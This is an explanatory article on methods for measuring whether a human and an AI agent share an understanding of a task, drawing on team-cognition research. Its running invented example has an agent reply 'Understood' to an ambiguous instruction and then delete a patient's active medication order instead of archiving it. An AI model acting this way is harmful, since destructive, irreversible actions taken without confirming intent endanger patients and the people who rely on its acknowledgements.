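# How to measure whether a human and an AI share an understanding of a task

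## What it means for a person and an AI to share an understanding of a task

Two partners share an understanding of a task when their ideas of what it requires and who will do which part are compatible enough for them to work together. Psychologists have studied shared understanding in human teams, such as aircrews and combat units, since the early 1990s. It now also matters between people and AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to do long tasks with little supervision. Asking both partners whether they agree is not enough to measure it, because they can agree in everything they say to each other and still intend different things.

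In an invented example, a hospital is moving its records to new software on Monday. On Friday, a pharmacist tells an AI agent to "clear the stale medication orders before Monday's migration". She wants it to archive discharged patients' orders that have been inactive for 90 days. The agent interprets this as an instruction to delete every order not edited for 30 days. It replies "Understood", and she goes home for the weekend.

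| Question about the task | Pharmacist's reading | Agent's reading |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to a stale order? | Archive it | Delete it |
| Whose orders count? | Discharged patients' | Every patient's |
| When is an order stale? | After 90 days without activity | After 30 days without an edit |
| Which records are in play? | The hospital's medication orders | The same |
| What is the deadline? | Before Monday's migration | The same |
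| Who does the work? | The agent | The same |

Suppose a patient on one of the wards has taken a blood thinner for six weeks at a dose that never needed changing, so nobody has edited the order for 40 days. The pharmacist expects the agent to leave the order alone, but the agent understands the task differently and deletes it, and on Monday morning the nurse finds no order for the drug. This is a hidden misunderstanding, a difference in how partners understand the task that neither has noticed and that does not appear in their conversation. It can happen even when the pharmacist is confident that the agent understood, because people tend to overestimate how well others have understood them.

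### Mental models, common ground and situation awareness

Team researchers would look for the fault in the partners' mental models. A mental model is a person's organised knowledge of how something works, used to explain it and predict what it will do. Mental models are simplified, and people often keep faulty ones because they work. The review *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022) repeats the psychologist Donald Norman's example of people who press a calculator's clear key many more times than they need to. Norman also pointed out that a researcher who studies such a user ends up with a model of the user's model. Every measure of understanding has this gap between the researcher's model and the person's own.

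A shared mental model is the overlap between team members' mental models of the task and of one another. According to Lim and Klein (2006), Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse proposed in 1993 that a team is most likely to do well if its members share four mental models. The equipment model covers the technology, and the task model covers procedures and strategies. The team interaction model covers roles and who tells what to whom. The team model covers teammates' habits, skills and beliefs. Later researchers often reduce the four to two, knowledge of the task and of the team.

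All three differences between the pharmacist and the agent concern the task, but knowledge of the team could still have prevented the problem. If she had known that this agent interprets ambiguous words by itself and deletes without asking, she would have spelled out what she wanted.

Common ground is stricter than overlap because partners must both know or assume something and also take each other to know or assume it. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, use the term "grounding" for the work partners do in conversation to build common ground. They use a model from Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, in which an utterance counts as a contribution only after the speaker presents it and the listener accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. Partners meet what Clark and Brennan call the grounding criterion when both believe that the listener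 has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", even if that understanding is imperfect.

The agent's "Understood" is an acknowledgement, which is the most obvious kind of evidence but a rather weak one. A listener who acknowledges instead of asking for a repair implies that she thinks she has understood, but she may be wrong. An agent that had misread "stale" would also have replied "Understood".

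The speaker learns more from a relevant next turn, because it shows how the listener understood what was said. Clark and Brennan borrow a Marx Brothers joke in which Groucho says he wants Chico to meet Mr. Jones, and Chico asks where he should meet him. Groucho can tell at once how Chico misunderstood him. If the agent had replied with the number of orders it was about to delete, the pharmacist would have had the same chance to notice the misunderstanding.

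How much evidence of understanding people want depends on what they are doing. In *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, Brennan describes two people who arrange to meet at a restaurant. If one of them will be at the bar anyway, and it hardly matters whether the other comes on time, he needs less evidence that his message got through. The pharmacist accepted a similarly low level of evidence for a job that could destroy records. Her loose phrasing was normal, though. Clark and Brennan argue that people minimise the effort the two partners spend together, and that offering a rough phrase and letting the partner query it often takes less effort than composing a perfect one. This saves effort only if the partner does query it.

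Situation awareness means knowing what is happening now (perception), what it means (comprehension) and what is likely to happen next (projection). *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by the US National Academies, takes this three-level definition from the engineer Mica Endsley. Suppose that a man who left the hospital four months ago is readmitted through the emergency department on Saturday. An agent that works from Friday's patient list will archive his old orders, even if it defines "stale" exactly as the pharmacist does. To get this right, the agent has to register the readmission (perception), treat his orders as no longer those of a discharged patient (comprehension) and anticipate that the ward may look for them on Monday (projection).

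A mental model lasts longer than situation awareness, which changes with the situation. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* argues that researchers confuse the two, and that some claim to have identified a person's mental model when they have only recorded what the person knew at one moment.

### Similarity, accuracy and knowledge of the other's belief

A measure of shared understanding can capture three things. Similarity is how closely the partners' understandings match, whether or not either is right. Accuracy is how closely a partner's understanding matches the facts or the intended task. The third is each partner's knowledge of what the other believes.

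In *Measuring Team Knowledge*, Cooke, Salas and colleagues (2000) use an imaginary pilot and navigator to distinguish similarity from accuracy. The two take a ten-question test and give the same answer to six questions, so their similarity is 60%. The pilot gets four right and the navigator six, so their average accuracy is 50%. If they had given the same wrong answer to every question, their similarity would have been 100% and their accuracy 0%.

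The pharmacist and the agent agree on three of the six questions in the table above, so their similarity is 50%. That number depends heavily on which questions are asked. If the table included six more questions about deadlines and file names, and the two agreed on all of them, their similarity would rise to 75%, but the patient on the blood thinner would be no safer.

Accuracy needs a standard, and delegated work has an oddity here. If the standard is whatever the pharmacist intended, then she is right by definition, and the agent's accuracy is the same number as their similarity. The two measures come apart only when something outside both partners fixes the right answer. Suppose the hospital has a records policy, and that it requires exactly what she meant. Each property can then hold without the others:

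- In the story as told, the pharmacist's reading is accurate. The agent's reading does not match hers, and neither partner knows what the other has in mind.
- Change the story so that she too wants to delete everything unedited for 30 days, but expects the agent to archive, as the previous one did. Their readings now match. Both break the policy, and she is wrong about what the agent will do.
- Or suppose she asks for deletion after 60 days, and the agent replies that its settings make it delete after 30. They differ, and both are wrong. But each has the other's position exactly, and she can object before anything happens.

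The last version is an open disagreement, which is far better than a hidden one. For safety, then, knowing what the other partner believes may matter more than believing the same thing. There is some evidence for this from teams made up only of people. Cooke and colleagues describe a 1995 study by Jenkins and Rentsch, who asked team members to rate how important various things were and to guess a teammate's ratings. The total gap between the guesses and the teammate's real ratings predicted team effectiveness better than similarity did.

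People easily mistake a feeling of agreement for this kind of knowledge. On Friday evening, the pharmacist would say that she and the agent understood each other perfectly, even though she did not know what the agent was about to do.

### Compatible understandings

Partners can share an understanding of a task without knowing all the same things. Cooke and colleagues point out that "share" can mean to hold in common, as with a belief, or to divide, as with a dessert, and that team knowledge involves both. A surgeon and a nurse need some knowledge in common, but the nurse does not need to know everything the surgeon knows, only things that are compatible with it. Complete overlap would defeat the purpose of having a team, and several researchers whom Cooke and colleagues review consider it a liability because it invites groupthink.

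In the hospital, too, the pharmacist and the agent need the same expectations about which orders will leave the active list and whether anyone can bring them back. The pharmacist doesn't need to know which database tables hold the orders, and the agent can do the job without knowing how a blood thinner works. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* credits Jonker and colleagues with a similar definition from 2010, written to cover both people and AI agents, in which a shared mental model gives teammates compatible expectations.

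*Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) goes further and allows partners to hold different interpretations, or even to disagree, provided they understand the differences well enough to coordinate. This complicates measurement, because a low similarity score may reflect a dangerous gap or a sensible division of labour, and the score alone cannot show which. Someone has to decide beforehand what knowledge the partners must share.

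### What understanding means for an AI

These definitions come from research on people, and calling an agent's interpretation of an instruction a "mental model" suggests that the agent has a mind. Lindley and colleagues avoid this by defining understanding operationally. When they write that an agent understands something about the work, they mean the representations it maintains and the actions it produces, and make no claim about subjective comprehension. A representation can be a plan file, a stored specification or the contents of the context window, which is the text the model can take into account at one time. Many measures involve questioning both partners, so the definition should also include the agent's answers.

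An agent's plan, answers and actions can disagree. Its plan file might repeat the pharmacist's words, "clear the stale medication orders", which fit either reading. If she asks what "stale" means, it might give a textbook answer about patients discharged 90 days ago, then run a database command whose default filter is 30 days. A measure based on the plan or the answer would miss the misunderstanding, which shows up only in the command.

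Lindley and colleagues did not measure how often such conflicts occur, but their account of their own project makes them plausible. The team kept its goals and specifications in files for agents to use. It often left these files unchanged as its reasoning developed, but the agents still consulted them first. Lindley and colleagues also cite a 2026 finding by Gloaguen and colleagues that giving agents context files raised costs and did not generally improve task success, which suggests that agents don't necessarily act on what the files say, even when it is right.

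Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that it may not make sense to aim for mutual knowledge and mutual beliefs between people and language models. A model that has learned from human conversation can produce grounding acts, the acknowledgements and clarification requests with which people establish understanding, simply by reusing its partner's wording, so these acts don't show that the two share a plan. Poelitz and colleagues instead propose looking for common ground in successfully coordinated action.

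Their test is a puzzle in which a Helper sees a target pattern of four pieces and a Worker has to build it from a set of 24 that includes many lookalikes. Forty people each played one role, and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model now several generations old, played the other. Pairs more often reproduced the target exactly when the Helper could see the Worker's progress than when they had only text. The amount of talk did not differ significantly between the two conditions, so counting words would not have revealed the difference in errors.

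The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to calling an AI system a "teammate" because he thinks the word misleads users about what they are dealing with. He prefers "supertool" or "active appliance". The National Academies report kept the team metaphor on the grounds that what matters is what each member must do and know, whether that member is a person or an AI. It added that being on the same team does not give a person and an AI the same authority or responsibility.

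Compatible action seems to be enough to define a shared understanding. If the agent archives the right orders and leaves the rest, the patient gets his drug whether or not the agent believed anything. Compatible action is weaker as evidence, partly because it can come too late. Connecting to the database and counting orders fit both readings of the task, and the first action that fits only one may be the deletion. The agent can also act compatibly by luck. On a ward that closed four months ago, where every patient has gone home and nobody has touched an order since, both readings would select the same orders, and a trial run that only listed them would look perfect. Compatible action therefore has to include what the agent would do in situations that might arise during the job but haven't yet, and any measure can only sample those.

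### What to ask of a measure

A measure would have helped the pharmacist only if it examined both partners. She would have scored perfectly if tested alone. A shared mental model is a relation between two partners, so it cannot be found by studying only one of them, though research on human-AI teams has often tried. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* describes a 2020 experiment by Gervits and colleagues that gave robots a common knowledge framework but never elicited the mental model of the person working with them. It also describes a 2018 study by Hanna and Richards that relied on people's own ratings of how much understanding they shared with a virtual agent.

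A measure should show where the person's and the AI's understandings differ. With a similarity score of 50%, the pharmacist would have known that something was wrong, but she would have needed to see "delete" next to "archive" to know what to fix. Researchers can measure only what they think to ask about, so a questionnaire on deadlines and file formats would have missed the deletion.

The measure also has to work before the agent acts. Cooke and colleagues note that interviews and questionnaires, which usually take place away from the task, suit knowledge that changes over weeks or months but are too slow for a situation that changes from minute to minute. Observation and records of behaviour can keep up with the work, but they provide data only after it has begun.

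Finally, measuring shared understanding takes time and can interrupt the work. Cooke and colleagues warn that repeatedly stopping a team to question it can disrupt the task. Questions can also change the understanding they are supposed to measure. Asking people how far they trust an AI, for example, may make them more sceptical of it. Such a change would contaminate an experiment, but it could have helped the pharmacist, because asking either partner on Friday what "stale" meant might have been enough to reveal the difference.

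## Self-ratings and direct questions about the current situation

The easiest way to measure shared understanding is to ask the partners to rate it. On Friday evening, a colleague could have asked the pharmacist to rate a few statements, such as "The agent understood what I wanted", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Her score, the average of these ratings, would have been high.

Researchers have built several questionnaires of this kind for people who work with AI. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) presents a 13-item questionnaire on how well an AI seems to understand the user's values and how much it seems to act on them. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) tested two scales of perceived cooperation on 409 people. As the researchers had predicted, participants rated human partners highest, a program that followed fixed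 rules second and a program that had learned by trial and error last. The ratings therefore reflect real differences between partners, though not necessarily differences in understanding.

Liang and Banks (2025), in *On the Same Page*, studied what people mean when they say that an AI shares their understanding. They asked 162 ChatGPT users to paste in part of a conversation that had gone well or badly, and to describe how they and the AI seemed to understand the situation similarly and differently. The answers fell into eight themes. Some concern understanding, such as whether the AI grasped the user's words and was working towards the same goal. Others concern how smoothly the conversation ran or whether the user liked the result. Liang and Banks state that this perception is not the same as a match between mental models. They have since developed a questionnaire to measure it, described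 in *Perceived Shared Understanding Between Humans and Artificial Intelligence*.

The best-known self-rating of situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART. After a task, people rate ten general features of it, usually from 1 to 7. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) sets out the ten items and the formula:

SART score = U − (D − S)

D is the demand on attention, the sum of the ratings for how unstable, complex and variable the situation was. S is the supply of attention, the sum of the ratings for alertness, concentration, division of attention and spare mental capacity. U is understanding, the sum of the ratings for the quantity of information, its quality and the person's familiarity with the situation.

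Suppose the pharmacist fills this in on Friday. The job looked simple, so her demand ratings add up to 6. Her supply and understanding ratings each add up to 18, so her score is 18 − (6 − 18) = 30. On Saturday a nurse phones to say that orders are disappearing. Demand rises to 18, supply drops to 16 and understanding to 13, so her new score is 13 − (18 − 16) = 11. Her score has fallen by almost two-thirds, even though she has just found out what the agent is really doing.

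This case is invented, but published evidence supports the same conclusion. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a meta-review in the journal *Human Factors*, covers 14 systematic reviews that together include at least 477 studies. It describes a 2020 analysis by Mica Endsley, who found that most studies showed no significant correlation between SART scores and people's answers to factual questions about the situation. She attributes this to self-ratings reflecting confidence and workload. People who have just done well may also rate their awareness highly even if it was poor.

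### When both sides feel understood

A study of hospital handoffs, which involved only people, shows how much good ratings can differ from what the partners know. *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication* (Chang, Arora and colleagues, 2010) examined handoffs between first-year doctors, called interns, at a children's hospital in Chicago. At the end of a night shift, one intern briefed the next about the patients. The conditions were better than in many hospitals. The interns had 10 to 15 minutes, a designated room and supervision by more experienced doctors, according to UChicago Medicine's *Communication often fumbled during patient hand-offs in hospital* (2010).

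The researchers then questioned the two interns separately. The outgoing intern predicted what information the incoming intern would report as important for each patient, and why. The incoming intern listed the most important things they had been told, with the reasons. Both could consult the written handoff notes. Across 52 interviews about 72 patients, outgoing interns failed to convey the most important piece of information 60% of the time, although they believed they had conveyed it. The interns also disagreed about the reasons for 60% of the items, yet both groups rated the handoffs highly.

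An incoming intern who heard a fact but did not list it among the most important would also count as a failure, so the 60% does not mean that the interns had never heard the information. The University of Chicago laboratory that took part describes the result as a difference over what mattered most. That is still serious, because it affects what a doctor checks first when a patient gets worse.

Items about something to do got across 65% of the time and advice about what might happen 69%, but plain knowledge about the patient only 38%. If delegation to an AI works similarly, the instruction to clear the orders would get across more reliably than the background that explains which orders are safe to clear.

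Speakers misjudge how well they are understood, even when they know their words are ambiguous. Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, asked people to read out sentences such as "Angela shot the man with the gun" and convey one particular meaning. The speakers expected listeners to understand more often than they did. Schonwlad, in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, reports that listeners in the 40 pairs misunderstood 39% of the sentences and were just as confident when wrong as when right.

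Schonwlad also writes that when speakers thought they had been understood, they were wrong 46% of the time. Taken literally, this doesn't fit the 39%, because it would mean speakers were misunderstood more often when they felt understood than on average. The 46% makes more sense as the share of misunderstandings that speakers failed to notice. If so, asking speakers would have missed nearly half of the misunderstandings, and asking listeners how sure they were would not have helped find them.

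In a second experiment, Keysar and Henly played recordings to people who knew what the speaker meant but took no part in the conversation. These overhearers did not systematically overestimate how well the listener had understood. A colleague who knew what the pharmacist wanted and read her message to the agent might therefore judge better than she could how well the agent understood it. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) calls the error behind speakers' overestimates common-ground overestimation, the mistaken belief that a partner shares one's background knowledge or can see what one intends.

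People make a similar mistake about AI. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), participants wrote a system prompt, the standing instructions that tell a chatbot how to behave, and predicted how strongly it would bring out various traits. They ranked the traits in roughly the right order, but underestimated the ones they didn't want and overestimated the ones they did. The overestimates were large, with effect sizes between 0.74 and 1.19 standard deviations. More contact with the AI may not correct this. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), users who saw only the conversation became more confident in their assessments of a model's behaviour but no more accurate. Users who also saw a display of the model's internal activity did better.

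A fluent explanation can add to false confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people an AI's answers with its explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They overestimated the AI's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) are now old, and the questions were about facts, not a user's instructions. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that the pharmacist would have been any safer if the agent had replied with three confident paragraphs instead of "Understood".

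Familiar language may have the same effect. *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026), which studied only people, found that Italian speakers overestimated their understanding of a speaker more when they heard Spanish than when they heard a Chinese dialect. Mandarin speakers showed the reverse pattern. An agent that writes in the hospital's jargon could similarly lead its users to overestimate how well they understand it.

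Self-ratings are therefore useful only when they are low. If the pharmacist says she isn't sure the agent understood, somebody should check. Her saying she is sure is weak evidence that it did, because a hidden misunderstanding would not make her any less sure.

### Questions with checkable answers

A better approach is to ask partners about the situation itself and compare their answers with the facts. Researchers call such a question a probe. The most widely tested method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, which Endsley developed for simulators. If the hospital rehearsed its migration on a copy of the records system, a SAGAT test of the pharmacist would go like this:

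1. Researchers work out what she needs to know and write probes for each level of situation awareness: perception, comprehension and projection.
2. At a moment she can't predict, they freeze the simulation and blank her screens.
3. She answers 10 to 15 probes from memory, in two minutes at most. One might ask where a particular patient is now.
4. The simulation resumes, and the researchers freeze it again a few minutes later, at least two or three times in all.
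5. They compare each answer with the simulator's records and work out the share she got right at each level.

The freezes come at random and the screens go blank, so the participant can't prepare for the questions or look up the answers. *Measuring Situation Awareness* recommends scoring the three levels of situation awareness separately, because a combined score can hide which level was poor.

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the person answers questions while the task keeps running and the screens stay on. A signal alerts her to a waiting question. She accepts the question when she is ready, and the researcher records whether her answer is right and how long it takes. The reasoning is that people don't need to memorise everything if they know where to look, so someone with good awareness will find the answer quickly. But the person can put off a question until a quiet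 moment, and a slow answer may only mean that she was busy.

The third method, Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness, or QUASA, uses true and false statements. The person accepts or rejects each one and rates how confident she is. Simply counting the true statements she accepts would be misleading, because someone who accepts everything would get full marks. QUASA therefore borrows a formula from signal detection theory, the study of how well people can tell a signal from noise:

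d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of true statements that the person accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of false statements that the person accepts. The function z converts a share into the point on the bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.28.

If the pharmacist accepts 9 of 10 true statements and 2 of 10 false ones, her d′ is z(0.9) − z(0.2) = 1.28 − (−0.84) = 2.12. Someone who guesses, or who accepts everything, accepts true and false statements at the same rate and so scores 0. A more cautious colleague who accepts 8 of the true statements and 1 of the false ones also scores 2.12. The two can tell true from false equally well, but the pharmacist is more inclined to believe what she reads. Signal detection theory has a separate measure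 for that bias.

The formula doesn't work for rates of 0 and 1, where z is infinite. Thomas, Pierce and colleagues (2007), in *Interpreting Commander's Intent*, used a common fix, replacing these rates with 0.01 and 0.99. With only ten statements of each kind, a single error then changes a high score considerably. A perfect score is 4.65, and accepting one false statement lowers it to 3.61.

Thomas and colleagues used QUASA in a 2006 peacekeeping exercise with mostly Singaporean and some American staff and no AI partner. One group had basic chat and email, and the other also had video calls, shared maps and joint document editing. The group with basic tools had a mean d′ of 1.35, against 0.49 for the better-equipped group, which the researchers had expected to know more about what was going on. For someone with no bias towards accepting or rejecting, these scores correspond to about 75% and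 60% correct.

The software may not have been the cause, because about two-thirds of the group with basic tools had served in such operations before, compared with fewer than one in five of those who answered the question in the other group. Whatever the cause, the two groups' confidence did not differ significantly. The group that knew less did not seem to realise it, so a self-rating would probably have missed the difference.

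### Scoring two partners together

Each of these methods scores one person. To measure shared awareness, researchers have to compare both partners' answers to the same probe. For example, suppose the former patient who came back through the emergency department on Saturday is now on the cardiac ward, and someone asks both partners where he is.

| Result | Pharmacist | Agent | Do they agree? | Does comparing the answers reveal an error? |
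|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | Cardiac ward | Cardiac ward | Yes | There is none |
| One wrong | Cardiac ward | At home | No | Yes |
| Both wrong alike | At home | At home | Yes | No |
| Both wrong differently | Emergency department | At home | No | Yes |

Suppose a human and an AI answer ten probes. Both are right on five, only one of them is right on two, both give the same wrong answer on two, and they give different wrong answers on one. They agree on seven of the ten, so their similarity is 70%. Of their 20 answers, 12 are right, so their average accuracy is 60%. They share a correct understanding on only half of the probes. It is better to report all four counts than any one of these percentages, because each count calls for a different response.

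Outside a simulator, often nobody knows all the right answers. Comparing the partners' answers still shows where they differ, but it misses cases in which both are wrong in the same way, as they might be if both had worked from Friday's patient list. True-or-false statements can also hide disagreement, because each has only one wrong answer. Two partners who are both wrong will always match, even if one thinks the patient is at home and the other thinks he is in the emergency department.

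Many team scores don't show whether members misunderstand a situation in the same way. Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues (2021), in *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat*, studied groups of four fighter pilots. For each fact that mattered, an instructor gave each pilot 1 point for an accurate understanding and 0 otherwise, then added up the four scores. A total of 2 shows that two pilots were wrong, but not whether they had the same wrong understanding. Mansikka and colleagues also describe a 2018 study by Rosenman and colleagues that measured how similar team members' understandings were by averaging the agreement between each pair.

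### The dispute over performance

Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, examined 243 studies and concluded that people who score well on these tests also do their jobs better, as they should if situation awareness matters. She found that SAGAT and SPAM predicted performance equally well. She also compared their sensitivity, the share of studies in which a measure detected a difference it should have, such as between a good display and a poor one. Sensitivity was 94% for SAGAT, 73% for other questions asked during the task and 64% for SPAM.

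The 94% comes from 64 studies that used SAGAT as she recommends. Her figure for all 152 SAGAT studies is 85.5%, according to *Measuring Situation Awareness*.

Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) disputed the claim about performance in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*. Endsley had given a paper the top score for predictiveness if it reported at least one statistically significant positive link between awareness and performance, no matter how many links it tested. She had also excluded non-significant results from her average correlations.

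The typical paper reported three correlations from 24 participants. Bakdash and colleagues calculate that if the true correlation were 0.29, a single test of that size would be significant about 41% of the time. With three independent tests, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − (1 − 0.41)³, or about 80%. If one significant result is enough for full credit, most papers would therefore receive it, even though most individual tests would not be significant.

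Bakdash and colleagues quote Endsley's reason for this method, which was that not all situation awareness is relevant to every measure of performance. For example, a pilot's knowledge of the weather needn't predict how many enemy aircraft he shoots down. That is a fair point, but researchers have to decide what is relevant before they look at the results. Endsley used statistical significance to decide, so evidence against a link between situation awareness and performance could hardly count. When Bakdash and colleagues included all 241 results from 38 of the papers, the average correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.29.

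In a larger meta-analysis in *Theoretical Issues in Ergonomics Science*, Bakdash and his co-authors (2021) collected 678 results from 77 papers, covering ten measures of situation awareness. The average correlation with performance was 0.26, so awareness scores accounted for about 7% of the variation in performance. The plausible range for individual results was −0.15 to 0.60. They concluded that better awareness may not meaningfully improve performance, and that the main theories may need revision.

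One reply is that performance depends on much besides awareness, including luck. Another is that a correlation assumes a straight-line relationship. Mansikka and colleagues found a curve when they compared pilots' awareness with the number of friendly aircraft lost. In the easiest missions, their fitted curve predicts about 1.6 losses at an awareness score of 3.2 out of 4 and about 0.1 at a score of 3.5, which leaves almost no room for improvement at higher scores. The curve accounted for 86% of the variation in losses in those missions, and fitting a straight line to such data would make the link look weaker. But the study had only 15 groups of pilots, and the instructors scored awareness while reviewing a reconstruction of the mission, so its outcome could have influenced their scores. The link between awareness and the number of enemy aircraft shot down was much weaker and was significant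 only in the easiest missions.

Newer reviews have not settled the argument. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) pooled 87 studies and found a moderate positive link between situation awareness and performance. *Measuring Situation Awareness* calls SAGAT the current gold standard, but points out that all the evidence it found for SAGAT's validity came from Endsley's own reviews. This is less worrying because those reviews cover more than 200 studies by many researchers. There is little evidence on whether SAGAT gives consistent results.

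Bakdash and colleagues have the better argument about the size of the link, because they counted the results that Endsley left out. Their criticism doesn't apply to her finding that SAGAT detects differences in what people know, and that finding is more relevant to a hospital. A test that shows one partner thinks a patient is at home when he is on a ward is useful even if it can't predict how well the whole migration will go. However, SAGAT's 94% sensitivity means that it told experimental conditions apart in 94% of studies, not that it finds 94% of misunderstandings. The people who designed those studies also knew what they were looking for.

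### Asking the AI partner

Research on team awareness long left machines out because, as *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) explains, older machines had no awareness to measure. Studies with AI or robot partners have often still questioned only the person. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025), people played a reconnaissance game with an AI agent, and every minute the researchers asked them where both players were on the map and how much health each had left. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025), people answered one perception, one comprehension and one projection question about each robot vehicle. These scores measure how much the person knows about the machine, but not whether the machine has the person's position right.

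An agent based on a language model can answer the same probes as its human partner, and it is easier to test in one respect. The hospital can copy the agent's session at the moment of the freeze and question the copy, so the questions never enter the working agent's context. Switching off the copy's database access serves the same purpose as blanking the human's screens. The copy then has to answer from what is already in its context, which shows what information the agent is working from. If the database stays available, a right answer may show only that the agent can look things up when asked.

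Reply times, which SPAM relies on, are a poor measure for a language model because they depend on things like server load and answer length. Confidence is more promising. In one experiment, Steyvers and colleagues showed a model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability the model assigned to "true". This is close to a QUASA item, with the confidence rating taken from the model's internal probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues also cite evidence that such probabilities are more accurate than a model's stated confidence.

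A right answer shows that the agent has the information and can report it when asked, but not that the agent will use it. Questions about what the partner believes may be even less reliable. Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT* describes a test of 24 language models with 13,000 questions. The newest were more than 90% reliable at judging whether a statement was true, but struggled when a user said "I believe that" followed by something false. GPT-4o was among the models tested, so current ones may do better.

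A low score for the person can also mislead. *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (Festa, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that people who only monitored an automated task scored about half as well on SAGAT as people who did the task themselves. The pharmacist, at home on Saturday, would know almost nothing about the current state of the records, but that is a normal result of delegating the work and doesn't show that she and the agent disagree about the task.

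### Why state questions miss goals and definitions

The opposite case, a high score followed by a serious mistake, is more dangerous. Suppose that before the pharmacist leaves on Friday, someone asks her and the agent how many orders are on the active list, when the migration starts, whether the man who takes the blood thinner is still in the hospital, and when anyone last edited his order. Both could check the records and answer that he is on a ward and that his order is 40 days old. They could score 100% for shared awareness, and the agent would still delete the order.

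All these questions can be answered from the hospital's records, but the records don't show what the pharmacist meant by "stale" or "clear". Somebody has to ask her before marking the agent's answers about those words right or wrong. SAGAT's projection questions come closest to revealing the difference between her meaning and the agent's. If both partners had to predict which orders the ward would see on Monday, their answers would differ, though that question is already about what the agent will do.

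True-or-false statements can cover goals if someone writes them for that purpose. Thomas and colleagues based theirs on the commander's intent and kept them up to date by watching his meetings, chats and emails. One true statement was that sharing information with aid organisations fitted his intention to avoid civilian casualties. Keeping the statements current gets harder if the goals change. *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* (2026) argues that theories of team awareness assume reasonably well-defined tasks and objectives, an assumption that can fail when one partner is an open-ended AI agent.

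A statement about the goal can also be too general. The hospital might ask both partners whether it is acceptable to delete an order that a ward is still using. The pharmacist would say no, and the agent might too. But the agent could still delete the blood thinner order because it assumes that nobody is using an order that hasn't been edited for 40 days.

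## Comparing how each partner organises its knowledge of the task

The pharmacist and the agent know the same facts about the man on the blood thinner but connect them differently. She judges whether an order is stale partly by whether the patient has gone home, while the agent looks only at how long ago somebody edited it. Psychologists who study shared mental models look for such differences by asking people how the concepts in a task are related.

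To compare how partners organise their knowledge of a task, researchers ask each partner how the main concepts are connected, turn each partner's answers into a structure, and calculate how far the structures overlap. Researchers developed these methods for teams of people, and most of the evidence comes from such teams.

### Asking about connections

A common technique is the similarity rating. The researcher lists the concepts that matter, and each partner rates how closely related every pair is, usually from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (highly related). The number of ratings grows quickly because n concepts make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 concepts need 45 ratings and 20 need 190. Lim and Klein (2006), in *Team mental models and team performance*, gave Singaporean soldiers two lists of 14 statements, one about the task and one about the team, so each soldier had to make 182 ratings.

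In card sorting, each partner sorts cards, each naming one concept, into piles of concepts that belong together. The pharmacist might put "stale" in a pile with "patient status" and "inactivity", while the agent leaves "patient status" out of that pile. Sorting is usually quicker than rating every pair, but it shows only whether two concepts go together, not how closely.

Each partner makes a concept map by arranging the concepts, often as a sequence of steps. *Evaluating shared mental model measures* describes an experiment in which students put eight parts of a flight mission in order. The researchers then counted how many of the seven links between consecutive steps appeared in both partners' sequences. A causal map also shows the direction of influence between concepts. To make one, the students rated how much each part of the mission would increase or decrease each of the others, from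 −3 to +3.

These techniques do not all measure the same thing. In that experiment, 96 pairs of students connected the same eight concepts by rating their similarity, arranging them in a sequence and making a causal map. The strongest correlation between any two scores for how closely the pairs matched was only 0.26 in size, and the sequence scores had no significant relation to the other two. If all three techniques had captured one shared mental model, pairs that matched closely on one should have matched closely on the others. The choice of technique affected the scores more than the choice of formula.

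In *Mental Model Metrics and Team Adaptability*, Resick, Murase and colleagues (2010) found something similar in 56 four-person teams that ran a simulated city. Team members rated how ten decisions were related, ranked them by priority and rated the importance of each. The correlations between pairs of the three similarity scores were 0.42, 0.23 and 0.02.

*Measuring Cognition in Teams*, a review of the field, still judges all the existing methods viable in terms of reliability and validity. These results are compatible with that judgement, because two methods can each give consistent scores and predict something useful while measuring different kinds of knowledge. The hospital would have to choose its method based on the misunderstanding it is worried about. A sequence might reveal that the agent never checks whether a patient has gone home, whereas similarity ratings are better suited to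 showing what the partners think "stale" depends on.

### Turning ratings into a network

The program Pathfinder turns a partner's ratings into a network, in which each concept is a point and lines join closely related concepts. It works as follows:

1. It converts each rating into a distance by subtracting it from the highest rating and adding the lowest. On a scale from 1 to 7, a rating of 7 becomes a distance of 1, and a rating of 3 becomes a distance of 5.
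2. For each pair of concepts, it compares the direct distance with the length of every route through other concepts.
3. It links the two concepts only if no indirect route is shorter.

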